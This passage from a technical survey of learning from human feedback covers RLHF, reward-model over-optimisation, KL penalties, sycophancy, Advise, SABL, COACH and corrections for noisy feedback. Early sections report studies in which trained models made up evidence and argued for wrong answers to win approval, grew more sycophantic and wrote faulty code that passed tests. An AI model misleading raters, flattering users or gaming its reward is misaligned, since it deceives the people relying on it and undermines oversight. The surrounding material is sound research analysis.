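| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the answers were hardly more correct. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, but more of them passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

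However, the training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that the model could rarely work out the answer. Another language model judged the remaining text insufficient in 86–88% of cases. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

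Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the whole story and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept their other changes, including the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model could not learn the task, but does not by itself explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

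Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. Its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands, but is weak evidence about RLHF in general, where developers try to give the model the information it needs. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that deployed products trained on user feedback have misled people. Carroll had also worked on the study with simulated users, so the critique comes from someone who takes the general risk seriously.

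*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that a model can become less honest as it gains approval. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Optimising a reward model too far

RLHF can go wrong when the teacher misjudges the task or when the reward model mispredicts the teacher. A reward model can be accurate for ordinary responses and badly wrong about unusual ones. Training for high scores pushes the agent towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. The result is *over-optimisation*, in which predicted reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

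Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model in place of the human teacher. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting policy $\pi_0$ by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

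$$\mathrm{KL} = \text{average of } \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response, and the average is over responses from the new policy. The divergence is 0 if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the new policy gives more of the responses that the old one rarely gave. A simple way to optimise is to generate $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. This gives a divergence of about 6 for $n$ = 1,000 and about 10 for $n$ = 60,000.

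With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, true quality under this method closely followed

$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. Repeating the same labels four times did not help, while four times as many new labels helped a lot.

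Independent random errors cannot fully explain the fall. If true quality and the reward model's error are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of predicted reward adds half a point of true quality on average, so quality should still rise, only more slowly than predicted. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had some other form.

Methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem.

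Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of feedback can support optimisation. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons and at a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

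$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising further than about $\log(pM)$ gains little and risks over-optimisation. More feedback raises the limit very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

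In both sets of experiments, however, the large reward model was always right by definition, though Aouad and colleagues sometimes added random errors to its choices. The results therefore show what happens when a reward model mispredicts what the teacher wants. If the teacher prefers flattery, better predictions of her preferences make the agent more flattering.

### Penalising distance from the starting policy

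The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model before this stage of training. The agent then maximises

$$\text{average predicted reward} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but true quality at any given distance was no better than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Either way, the designer has to know where to stop, and predicted reward continues to rise past the peak. Finding the peak requires some other measure of quality.

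If people's judgements are biased, a penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far the agent shifts towards the responses they favour, but does not correct the bias. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its predicted reward and β is smaller when the penalty is stronger, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. Its odds of agreeing start at 0.25 and are multiplied by $e^{\beta}$, so it agrees 40% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3. A stronger penalty reduces this effect, but also limits everything useful that the chatbot could learn.

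Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism and measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They gave a language model questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had it write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses, which is one way to optimise against a reward model, increased sycophancy on those questions and decreased it on the others.

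The share of comparisons that agreement wins does not determine whether the reward model favours it on average, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones, in either direction. The standard model of comparisons sets the difference in reward between two responses equal to the log odds that people prefer the first. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the error is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average.

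Shapira and colleagues also suspect that bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the response, because that person may share the response's mistake. This is untested, but it would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which come from users judging the answers to their own questions.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from responses that agree with false beliefs to keep such agreement at its original rate. In the example above, they would subtract 1 point. Of the corrections that work, this one changes the trained policy least, but they did not try it in training. It also requires a reliable way to tell that the user is wrong and that the response agrees with her, and the ratings do not contain that information.

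The penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. Suppose the average predicted reward is 0 under the reference policy, which gives a response scoring above $t$ with probability $\varepsilon$. A new policy could produce one of these responses with probability $q$ and otherwise follow the reference policy. Its average predicted reward would be at least $qt$, and its KL divergence from the reference policy would be at most $q \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

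If scores are normally distributed, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is roughly $t^2/2$ for large $t$. The divergence then grows faster than the gain, so extreme responses are not worth pursuing. But if $\varepsilon = 1/t^3$, the divergence is only $3q \log t$. With $t$ = 1,000 and $q$ = 1%, the policy gains at least 10 points for a divergence of at most 0.21. With $t$ = 1,000,000 and $q$ = 0.1%, it gains at least 1,000 points for a divergence of at most 0.04. Predicted reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy barely changes, however strong the penalty is. If the extreme scores are errors, the agent is no better than before and occasionally produces an absurd response that the reward model scores highly.

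Real reward models cannot give infinitely high scores, and a designer can also cap the scores. This removes the runaway gain but leaves all the errors below the cap. Shapira and colleagues show that even a modest number of very high scores can reverse the effect of training when the penalty is weak. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief half the time before training. Corrections always score 1, while agreeing responses score 0 except for one in a thousand, which scores 10. Under a stronger penalty (β = 0.5), training reduces agreement to 41%, but under a weaker one (β = 1), it raises agreement to 89%. A designer who tested the chatbot under the stronger penalty and then relaxed it would see agreement rise instead of fall.

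## Does it help to read feedback as a verdict on the action?

An agent can treat "good" and "bad" as the teacher's opinion on whether an action was right, instead of as rewards to collect. It then has no reason to repeat a loop of actions just to earn praise. But it still learns the wrong action if the teacher keeps making the same mistake, and it may not know what to do when the environment changes. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that feedback between people also works best as information about the value of an action.

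### Why loops stop paying

A reward-maximising dog in the garden would keep walking the six-step loop through the flowers, because the praise on it outweighs the blame. A dog that reads feedback as verdicts has learned that, in the middle of the top row, going right is "good" and going down is "bad", so it goes right and reaches the house. Neither the praise on the rest of the loop nor the discount factor affects that choice.

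TAMER's agent also avoids such loops, because it compares only the next press. But TAMER predicts how much praise an action will get, while a verdict learner estimates how likely the action is to be right, which can lose information. In the mail robot example, a TAMER agent prefers the post room, which earns +10, to the side corridor, which earns +1. A verdict learner that counts each as one "good" has no preference. If it picks at random each time, it makes one detour on average before delivering the mail.

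### Counting the verdicts

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Advise. It assumes that each of the teacher's labels is correct with probability $C$, independently of the others. Suppose an action has received $r$ "right" labels and $w$ "wrong" ones. If the action is right, the probability of these labels is $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it is wrong, the probability is $(1-C)^r C^w$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

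$$P(\text{action is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta = r - w$. Only the difference matters, so three praises and no blame count the same as thirteen praises and ten blames.

With $\Delta = 3$ and $C = 0.8$, the probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98%. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the probability for the same $\Delta$ falls to 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or 77%. At that accuracy, the agent would need ten more praises than blames to reach 98%.

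If only one action in each state is right, blame for one action is also evidence for the others. The odds that action $a$ is right rather than action $b$ are $\left(C/(1-C)\right)^{\Delta_a - \Delta_b}$. Advise uses these odds to set the probability of taking each action. When there is also an environment reward, Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from its own experience.

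Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. A program labelled the agent's moves, and the agent also received the game's own reward. They compared Advise with three methods that turn each label into a number, including ordinary reward shaping. They scaled the results so that 0 is an agent without feedback and 1 is the best possible total over 300 games. When the program labelled every move correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while reward shaping scored 0.54 and 0.11.

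When the teacher labelled half the moves with 80% accuracy, Advise did best in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13, against 0.25 for the best of the other methods. Its main advantage was that it did not do clearly worse than the unaided agent in any condition, while each of the other methods did in at least one.

Reward shaping also produced loops, even when the game also gave a correct reward. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in an infinite loop if each label was worth more than 1 point, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep the value at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until an approaching ghost drove it away.

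### Choosing the teacher's accuracy

Advise needs an estimate of $C$. When the feedback was 80% accurate, an estimate of 55% made it almost useless, because the agent gave it so little weight. An estimate of 100% sped up learning in both games. Assuming perfect feedback is risky in general, because the formula then treats one instance of praise as proof that a move is good. In these games, though, the agent could still learn from the game's reward that a praised move was bad.

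An agent without such a reward cannot estimate $C$ from the labels alone. If it asks for every judgement twice, a teacher who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 20% of the time both repeat their answer 68% of the time. The designer therefore has to decide which teacher the agent has.

### People as teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, tested Advise with feedback from 26 people. The volunteers watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A new agent then played 1,000 games, combining this fixed set of judgements with Q-learning on the game's reward. Cederborg and colleagues set $C$ to 0.7.

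On one board, the agents' average score over the 1,000 games was 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The human teachers probably did better because the simulated teacher knew only one way of winning and labelled other good moves as bad.

The gains were fairly small because Q-learning eventually solved these boards anyway. The experiment shows that people's judgements sped up learning, but not how an agent would have done with those judgements alone.

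### What silence means

The volunteers in Cederborg and colleagues' study gave no feedback on 30% of the moves. Advise ignores silence, but silence can be informative. If a teacher praises nearly every correct action and rarely punishes, silence suggests a mistake, whereas silence from a teacher who speaks up only when something goes wrong suggests that the action was fine.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, modelled this with three probabilities. The teacher misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. She then stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ if she thinks the action was correct and $\mu^-$ if she thinks it was wrong. This gives

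$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose a teacher misjudges 5% of actions, and stays silent after 10% of the actions she considers correct and 90% of those she considers wrong. She then stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about 6, while an explicit "bad" multiplies them by 19. If she had the opposite habit, silence would be evidence that the action was correct, and if the two silence rates were equal, it would not be evidence either way.

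Loftin and colleagues' basic algorithm, SABL, needs the teacher's habits as an input, but a second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has made the right action fairly clear in some situations, I-SABL checks whether silence there tends to follow right or wrong actions. It uses this pattern to interpret silence in other situations, and keeps revising its estimates of the habits and the correct actions together.

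In the user studies, volunteers taught a virtual dog to run towards rats that appeared at 12 points around the screen, and the dog learned only from their feedback. In the first study, SABL assumed that volunteers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, so it ignored silence. It learned the right response to every rat in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm that averaged the feedback for each action and also ignored silence, and 19% for one that counted silence as a reward of 0.

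Silence cannot explain the whole difference, because two of these algorithms ignored it. Another likely reason is that an average doesn't show how much feedback an action received. An action blamed once by mistake and an action blamed five times with good reason both average −1, but SABL assigns the second a much higher probability of being wrong. SABL also counted only the last press for each action, so a teacher could correct a slip immediately.

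In the second study, I-SABL learned the full task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version of SABL that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed any training in this study. Many had experience with dogs, which made them more likely to reward correct actions and say nothing about wrong ones, and I-SABL could benefit most from such teachers. Across the two volunteer studies, 125 of 227 sessions followed this pattern, but most of the paid workers recruited online used both praise and blame freely.

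In these studies, the dog's choice did not affect where the next rat appeared, so they did not test whether reading feedback as a verdict on the action avoids loops. Loftin and colleagues also simulated a grid in which moves did affect what came next. The table shows how many steps the agent needed to identify the policy the simulated teacher was teaching.

| Teacher's habit | I-SABL | SABL, assuming both praise and blame | SABL, assuming mostly praise | SABL, assuming mostly blame |
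|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both praise and blame | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praise | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mostly blame | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence slowed the agent's learning, while misreading it usually prevented learning. Inferring the teacher's habit worked almost as well as knowing it in advance. I-SABL can still misread silence if the habit changes. One volunteer began by rewarding every correct response and ignoring mistakes, then rewarded correct responses only at random as the dog improved, so silence that at first meant "wrong" later often followed a correct response.

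Cederborg and colleagues found that treating silence as approval improved learning, even when they had told the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. This may have more to do with the recorded games than with the teachers. The experimenters had played those games themselves, so most moves were reasonable, and labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad".

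### Judging the agent against its own past

SABL and Advise both assume that an action that is right now will still be right later. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people do not judge actions this way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Each worker first saw the dog take one of three routes twice: straight through the forbidden squares, a safe detour, or the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

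People rated the first step of the detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had previously broken the rules, −18.3 if it had taken the detour before, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. People therefore praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticized it when they expected better.

This is a problem for a learner that stores verdicts. If the teacher praises the detour ten times while the dog is still bad at the task, the teacher has to criticize it ten times before Advise returns to even odds that the detour is right.

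MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from the start. Suppose the forbidden route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of +5 for a dog that always takes the forbidden route, but −5 once the dog always takes the best route. The best route's advantage falls from +10 to 0 as the dog adopts it, which would explain why teachers praise less as a pupil improves.

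The ratings do not fit this formula exactly. A dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for doing so again, but people gave it −18.3. The formula also predicts harsher ratings for a dog that had previously taken the best route, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. The experiment clearly shows that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour, but gives weaker support for the claim that it follows the advantage precisely.

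### Learning from an advantage

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". An ordinary actor-critic method has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. In COACH, the teacher takes the critic's place. After feedback $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, the agent changes its policy's parameters $\theta$ by

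$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ makes the update larger for rare actions, to compensate for how seldom the agent tries them.

For example, suppose the corridor robot is at first equally likely to go left or right. With a standard softmax policy and α = 1, one "good" for going right raises its probability to 73%, and a second raises it to 82%. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these steps follow the gradient of the true return, and the agent converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

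Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state doesn't change COACH's average update, so the extra 0.2 per step that kept the corridor robot from the door does not create a loop for COACH. But if the teacher praises every action equally, the updates cancel out only on average. In any single run, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happens to do first and may settle into an arbitrary behavior.

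Tests of Deep COACH with up to 40% of the feedback reversed showed that COACH also tolerates random mistakes. A larger problem is that the teacher has to judge the agent's current policy by watching it. If she doesn't notice that the policy has improved, she will praise actions that are now worse than the agent's usual behavior.

### Training a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from its camera image every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller whose buttons gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes.

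A TAMER agent learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced one such failure. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

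TAMER failed here because it treats each reward as a target for its predictions. Suppose it predicts 3 for staying and 2.5 for driving. If a single reward of 1 moves the prediction for staying halfway toward 1, that prediction falls to 2, and driving now looks better. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading feedback as an advantage. COACH could also credit a +4 to a long stretch of earlier actions, with a weight that took almost four minutes to halve, while TAMER spread its credit over less than a second. The trainer first lured the robot to the cylinder with the ball, then used COACH's longer window to teach it to approach the cylinder. The experiment also had only one trainer, who knew how COACH worked.

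### Comparing feedback only with recent feedback

A more recent method, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), keeps the idea that standards change but does not require feedback to match an advantage. *Pref-GUIDE* used recordings of 50 people who had rated agents continuously in three visual games. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, although random error could produce a similar pattern.

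Suppose a teacher rates clumsy searching +0.4 early on and good searching +0.2 later, when she expects more. A model trained to predict the ratings will prefer clumsy searching. Pref-GUIDE instead trains a reward model on comparisons between ratings, made only within windows of ten ratings, or about five seconds. Each window yields 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale.

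When the feedback was good, this worked better than predicting the ratings directly. A version that combined the reward models of all 50 people was more robust to poor feedback, and in the more complex games it outperformed a reward written by experts. The initial training with people also used a sparse reward from the game, so the results don't isolate the effect of human feedback.

Bahrpeyma extends the point about changing standards beyond human teachers, arguing that any training signal that depends on the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. Pref-GUIDE's agent still learns by maximising the output of a reward model, which raises the question of what happens if that output is an advantage.

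### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The same question arises when people compare two short clips of behaviour, as in RLHF. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip that collected more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this seems wrong. The agent loses 1 point per step, and both clips last two steps. In one, it heads for the goal, and in the other it wastes moves that will lose it 4 points overall. Both clips collected −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either, but most would surely prefer the one where the agent heads for the goal.

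Knox and colleagues instead assume that people compare *regret*, the amount by which each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The regret of a step is the negative of its *optimal advantage* $A^*$, which compares the action with the best policy instead of the agent's current one. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}}$$

This is 98% in the example. Knox and others found earlier that the regret model fits people's choices better than the usual model does.

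If people do choose this way, a system designed to learn a reward function learns $A^*$ instead. This does no harm if the system learns $A^*$ perfectly. The best action in each state has an optimal advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so no loop can give the agent a positive total. The agent can maximise the sum of these advantages with any discount factor and still find the best policy.

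Comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the zero point. In the corridor, if each step loses 1 point and there is no discounting, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left from squares 2 to 4. Adding 1.5 to both predicts the same choices. But going through the door from square 4 now adds 1.5 once, while stepping left and then right again adds 1 every lap, so a robot that maximizes the total never goes through the door. Subtracting a large enough constant would instead make it hurry to any ending.

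A robot that picks the action with the highest learned advantage goes right in every case. Knox and colleagues recommend this when the regret model holds. They compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs on small simulated grids. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the best available loop predicted which approach did better, as in the corridor. Adding comparisons that showed what happens after a run ends, with a reward of 0 from then on, moved the zero point closer to where it belonged, but not all the way. A program made all the choices according to the regret model, so the experiment shows what follows if people judge by regret but doesn't test how closely they do.

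This also suggests a different explanation of how chatbots learn. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the response with the highest predicted score, ignoring how it might affect the rest of the conversation. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting γ to 0 without a clear reason. If the score is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest one is correct because it already reflects later consequences. The training procedure is the same either way, but the advantage interpretation requires the people who compare responses to foresee those consequences.

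*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people know or can estimate the advantage. It proposes a compromise that requires them only to understand what the policy they are judging will lead to. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that an action's value also depends on which policy the agent follows afterwards. If the corridor robot steps right in square 3 but then wastes two moves, the step has an optimal advantage of 0, but the regret is 2 if the wasted moves are counted. A method that assumes perfect behaviour after every clip can therefore misread a judgement of an agent that makes mistakes.

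### When the verdict is wrong

None of these methods corrects a consistent mistake. In World 2, where the council no longer recycles yoghurt pots, the teacher still presses "good" every time the robot recycles one. With $C = 0.8$, after ten such presses Advise calculates odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, that recycling is right. This calculation treats the presses as independent, but all ten come from the same outdated belief. Even if they are counted as one judgement, the odds are four to one in favour of the wrong action.

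Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. Allowing for this would make the agent less confident, which would help if it could ask someone else, but would not identify the right action.

Verdicts can be wrong even if the teacher is clear about what she wants. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that feedback can also reflect people's false beliefs about how the environment works, and that standard methods can mistake these for preferences. Suppose the mail robot's teacher wrongly believes that the lift is broken, and presses "bad" whenever the robot heads towards it. A robot that follows her verdicts learns to take a longer route, while one rewarded only for delivering mail could try the lift and find that it works.

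### When the environment changes

A verdict on an action combines what the teacher wants with how to get it. The corridor robot learns to go right in every square, but not that it should reach the door. If someone moves the door to square 1, the robot keeps going right until the teacher has corrected it in each square. The myopic agents in the frog's maze had a similar problem when Knox and Stone blocked the usual route.

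An agent can recover some of this by inferring which goal would explain the verdicts. Loftin and colleagues did this in a simulated grid of 225 squares. Their agent had the map and assumed that the teacher wanted the best route to one of 48 possible goals, while avoiding neither, one or both of two kinds of obstacle, which left 192 possible policies. With a teacher who used both praise and blame, I-SABL identified the right policy in about 44 steps, which gave it the correct action in many squares it had never visited. An agent that has inferred the goal can also plan a new route if the old one is blocked.

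The method needs a list of possible goals that includes the right one, and a teacher whose verdicts fit that goal. The teacher who thinks the lift is broken may seem to want the robot to avoid the lift. The robot would then avoid it in every new plan, even when the stairs are closed.

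## Can wrong feedback be found and corrected?

An algorithm can correct many wrong pieces of feedback, but only by using information from outside the feedback itself. REPaIR, for example, checks feedback against a correct environment reward. Where no such reward exists, the designer may be able to use the teacher's known error rate, a few judgements known to be correct, or feedback from several teachers whose mistakes are unrelated.

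### Undoing known error rates

The corridor robot stepped back and forth in front of the door because its teacher reversed praise with probability 0.1 and blame with probability 0.3. Her presses therefore averaged 0.6*f* + 0.2, where *f* is the correct feedback. A designer who knows both error rates can subtract 0.2 from every press and divide the result by 0.6, so that the presses average *f*. An observed +1 becomes 0.8/0.6 = 4/3, and an observed −1 becomes −1.2/0.6 = −2.

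The averages now come out right:

$$\text{good action:} \quad 0.9 \times \tfrac{4}{3} + 0.1 \times (-2) = 1$$

$$\text{bad action:} \quad 0.3 \times \tfrac{4}{3} + 0.7 \times (-2) = -1$$

On average, the robot receives what an error-free teacher would have given it, so going through the door is again worth more than the loop.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted this correction from research on mislabelled data. If the teacher reverses praise with probability $a$ and blame with probability $b$, a press $r$ of +1 or −1 becomes

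$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - (b - a)}{1 - a - b}$$

The paper also extends the correction to rewards with more than two levels, and proves that Q-learning with the corrected reward converges to the best policy.

Correcting the rewards increases their variance, from 0.36 to 1 for a good action. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples the agent needs grows in proportion to $1/(1-a-b)^2$, which is about 2.8 here and 25 if the two error rates add up to 0.8. If they add up to 1, the presses contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

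The correction shifts and scales the value of every press in the same way, so it makes no difference to a myopic agent, which considers only the immediate reward. It matters when the agent adds up rewards over time and the zero point affects whether finishing the task gives a higher total than continuing.

For that purpose the designer needs separate error rates for praise and blame, not just the overall rate. If half the actions are good, this teacher is wrong 20% of the time overall. A designer who assumed a 20% error rate for both would divide every press by 0.6 and subtract nothing. The average corrected press would be *f* + 0.33, and at γ = 0.9 the loop would be worth 2.8 and the door only 1.33.

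When the rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. Their program collects repeated rewards for each state and action, treats the most common one as true, and counts how often the others differ from it. This works only if the true reward for a given state and action never varies and the majority is right in every state. With the teacher who is wrong 70% of the time in ten of 100 states and 3% of the time in the rest, the program would treat her mistakes in the ten bad states as true and count her correct presses as errors. It would estimate her error rate at about 6%, when the true rate is about 10%, and make the wrong corrections.

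Wang and colleagues added errors to the built-in rewards of two control tasks and seven Atari games. Correcting the rewards with estimated error rates raised the average score across five of the games by 85% at an error level of 0.1 and by 81% at 0.3. At the higher level, however, correction lowered the score in Seaquest from 409 to 262. The added errors depended only on the true reward, never on the state, so the tests did not include a teacher who makes more mistakes in some states than in others. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the error model to continuous rewards but keeps this restriction.

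### An automatic judge with measured error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the correction to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Instead of a human teacher, a model that reads images and text judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task.

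The outside information came from comparing the judge's verdicts with labelled outcomes on a held-out third of the 7,560 tasks, which gave separate error rates for each operating system. If a judge misses 20% of successes and passes 10% of failures, for example, the correction changes the reward for "done" from 1 to 1.29 and the reward for "not done" from 0 to −0.14, so that successes average 1 and failures average 0.

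The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed on three benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected verdicts, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
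| Corrected verdicts, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected verdicts did better in every comparison, but it is not clear why. An agent trained on a single system gets one verdict per run, and the correction shifts and stretches all its verdicts equally. Sumyk and Kosovan note that this makes no difference on average to the kind of training they used. Yet the correction added an average of 5.1 percentage points for these agents and only 1.6 for the shared agent, where it could be expected to help because the judge's error rates differed between systems. Their paper doesn't report how much results varied from run to run, so part of the gain may come from chance. The changed size of the rewards may also have contributed.

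Measured error rates can also go out of date. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that an improving agent reaches new screens, where the judge may make more or different mistakes. If the agent learns to end on a screen where the task only looks finished, the judge will pass more failures than it did during calibration, and the old correction will give those failures too much reward.

### Filtering out suspect judgements

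Changing every press in the same way cannot show which presses were wrong. CANDERE-COACH, the algorithm that Li and colleagues built on Deep COACH, tries to identify them individually:

1. Before the agent starts, a classifier learns from a small set of correct judgements. Given a state and an action, it predicts the probability that the right verdict is "good".
2. The agent acts, the teacher judges some of its actions, and the program stores these judgements and draws a batch of them.
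3. The classifier gives each judgement a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the teacher's verdict. If it is 95% sure that an action is good, "good" has a loss of 0.05 and "bad" has a loss of 3.
4. The program sorts the batch by loss and keeps as large a share as it expects to be correct. At an error rate of 30%, it keeps the 70% with the lowest losses.
5. It reverses the verdicts with the very highest losses, since a wrong "good" must be a "bad". The designer chooses how many to reverse.
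6. The agent and the classifier both train on the kept and reversed verdicts.

The classifier has to keep learning because the agent moves on to situations that the first examples did not cover. In the pole-balancing task, with 30% of the feedback wrong, a classifier started with 25 clean judgements and then stopped learning. Only about 70% of the judgements it kept were correct, no better than the unfiltered feedback. With continued training, about 95% were correct.

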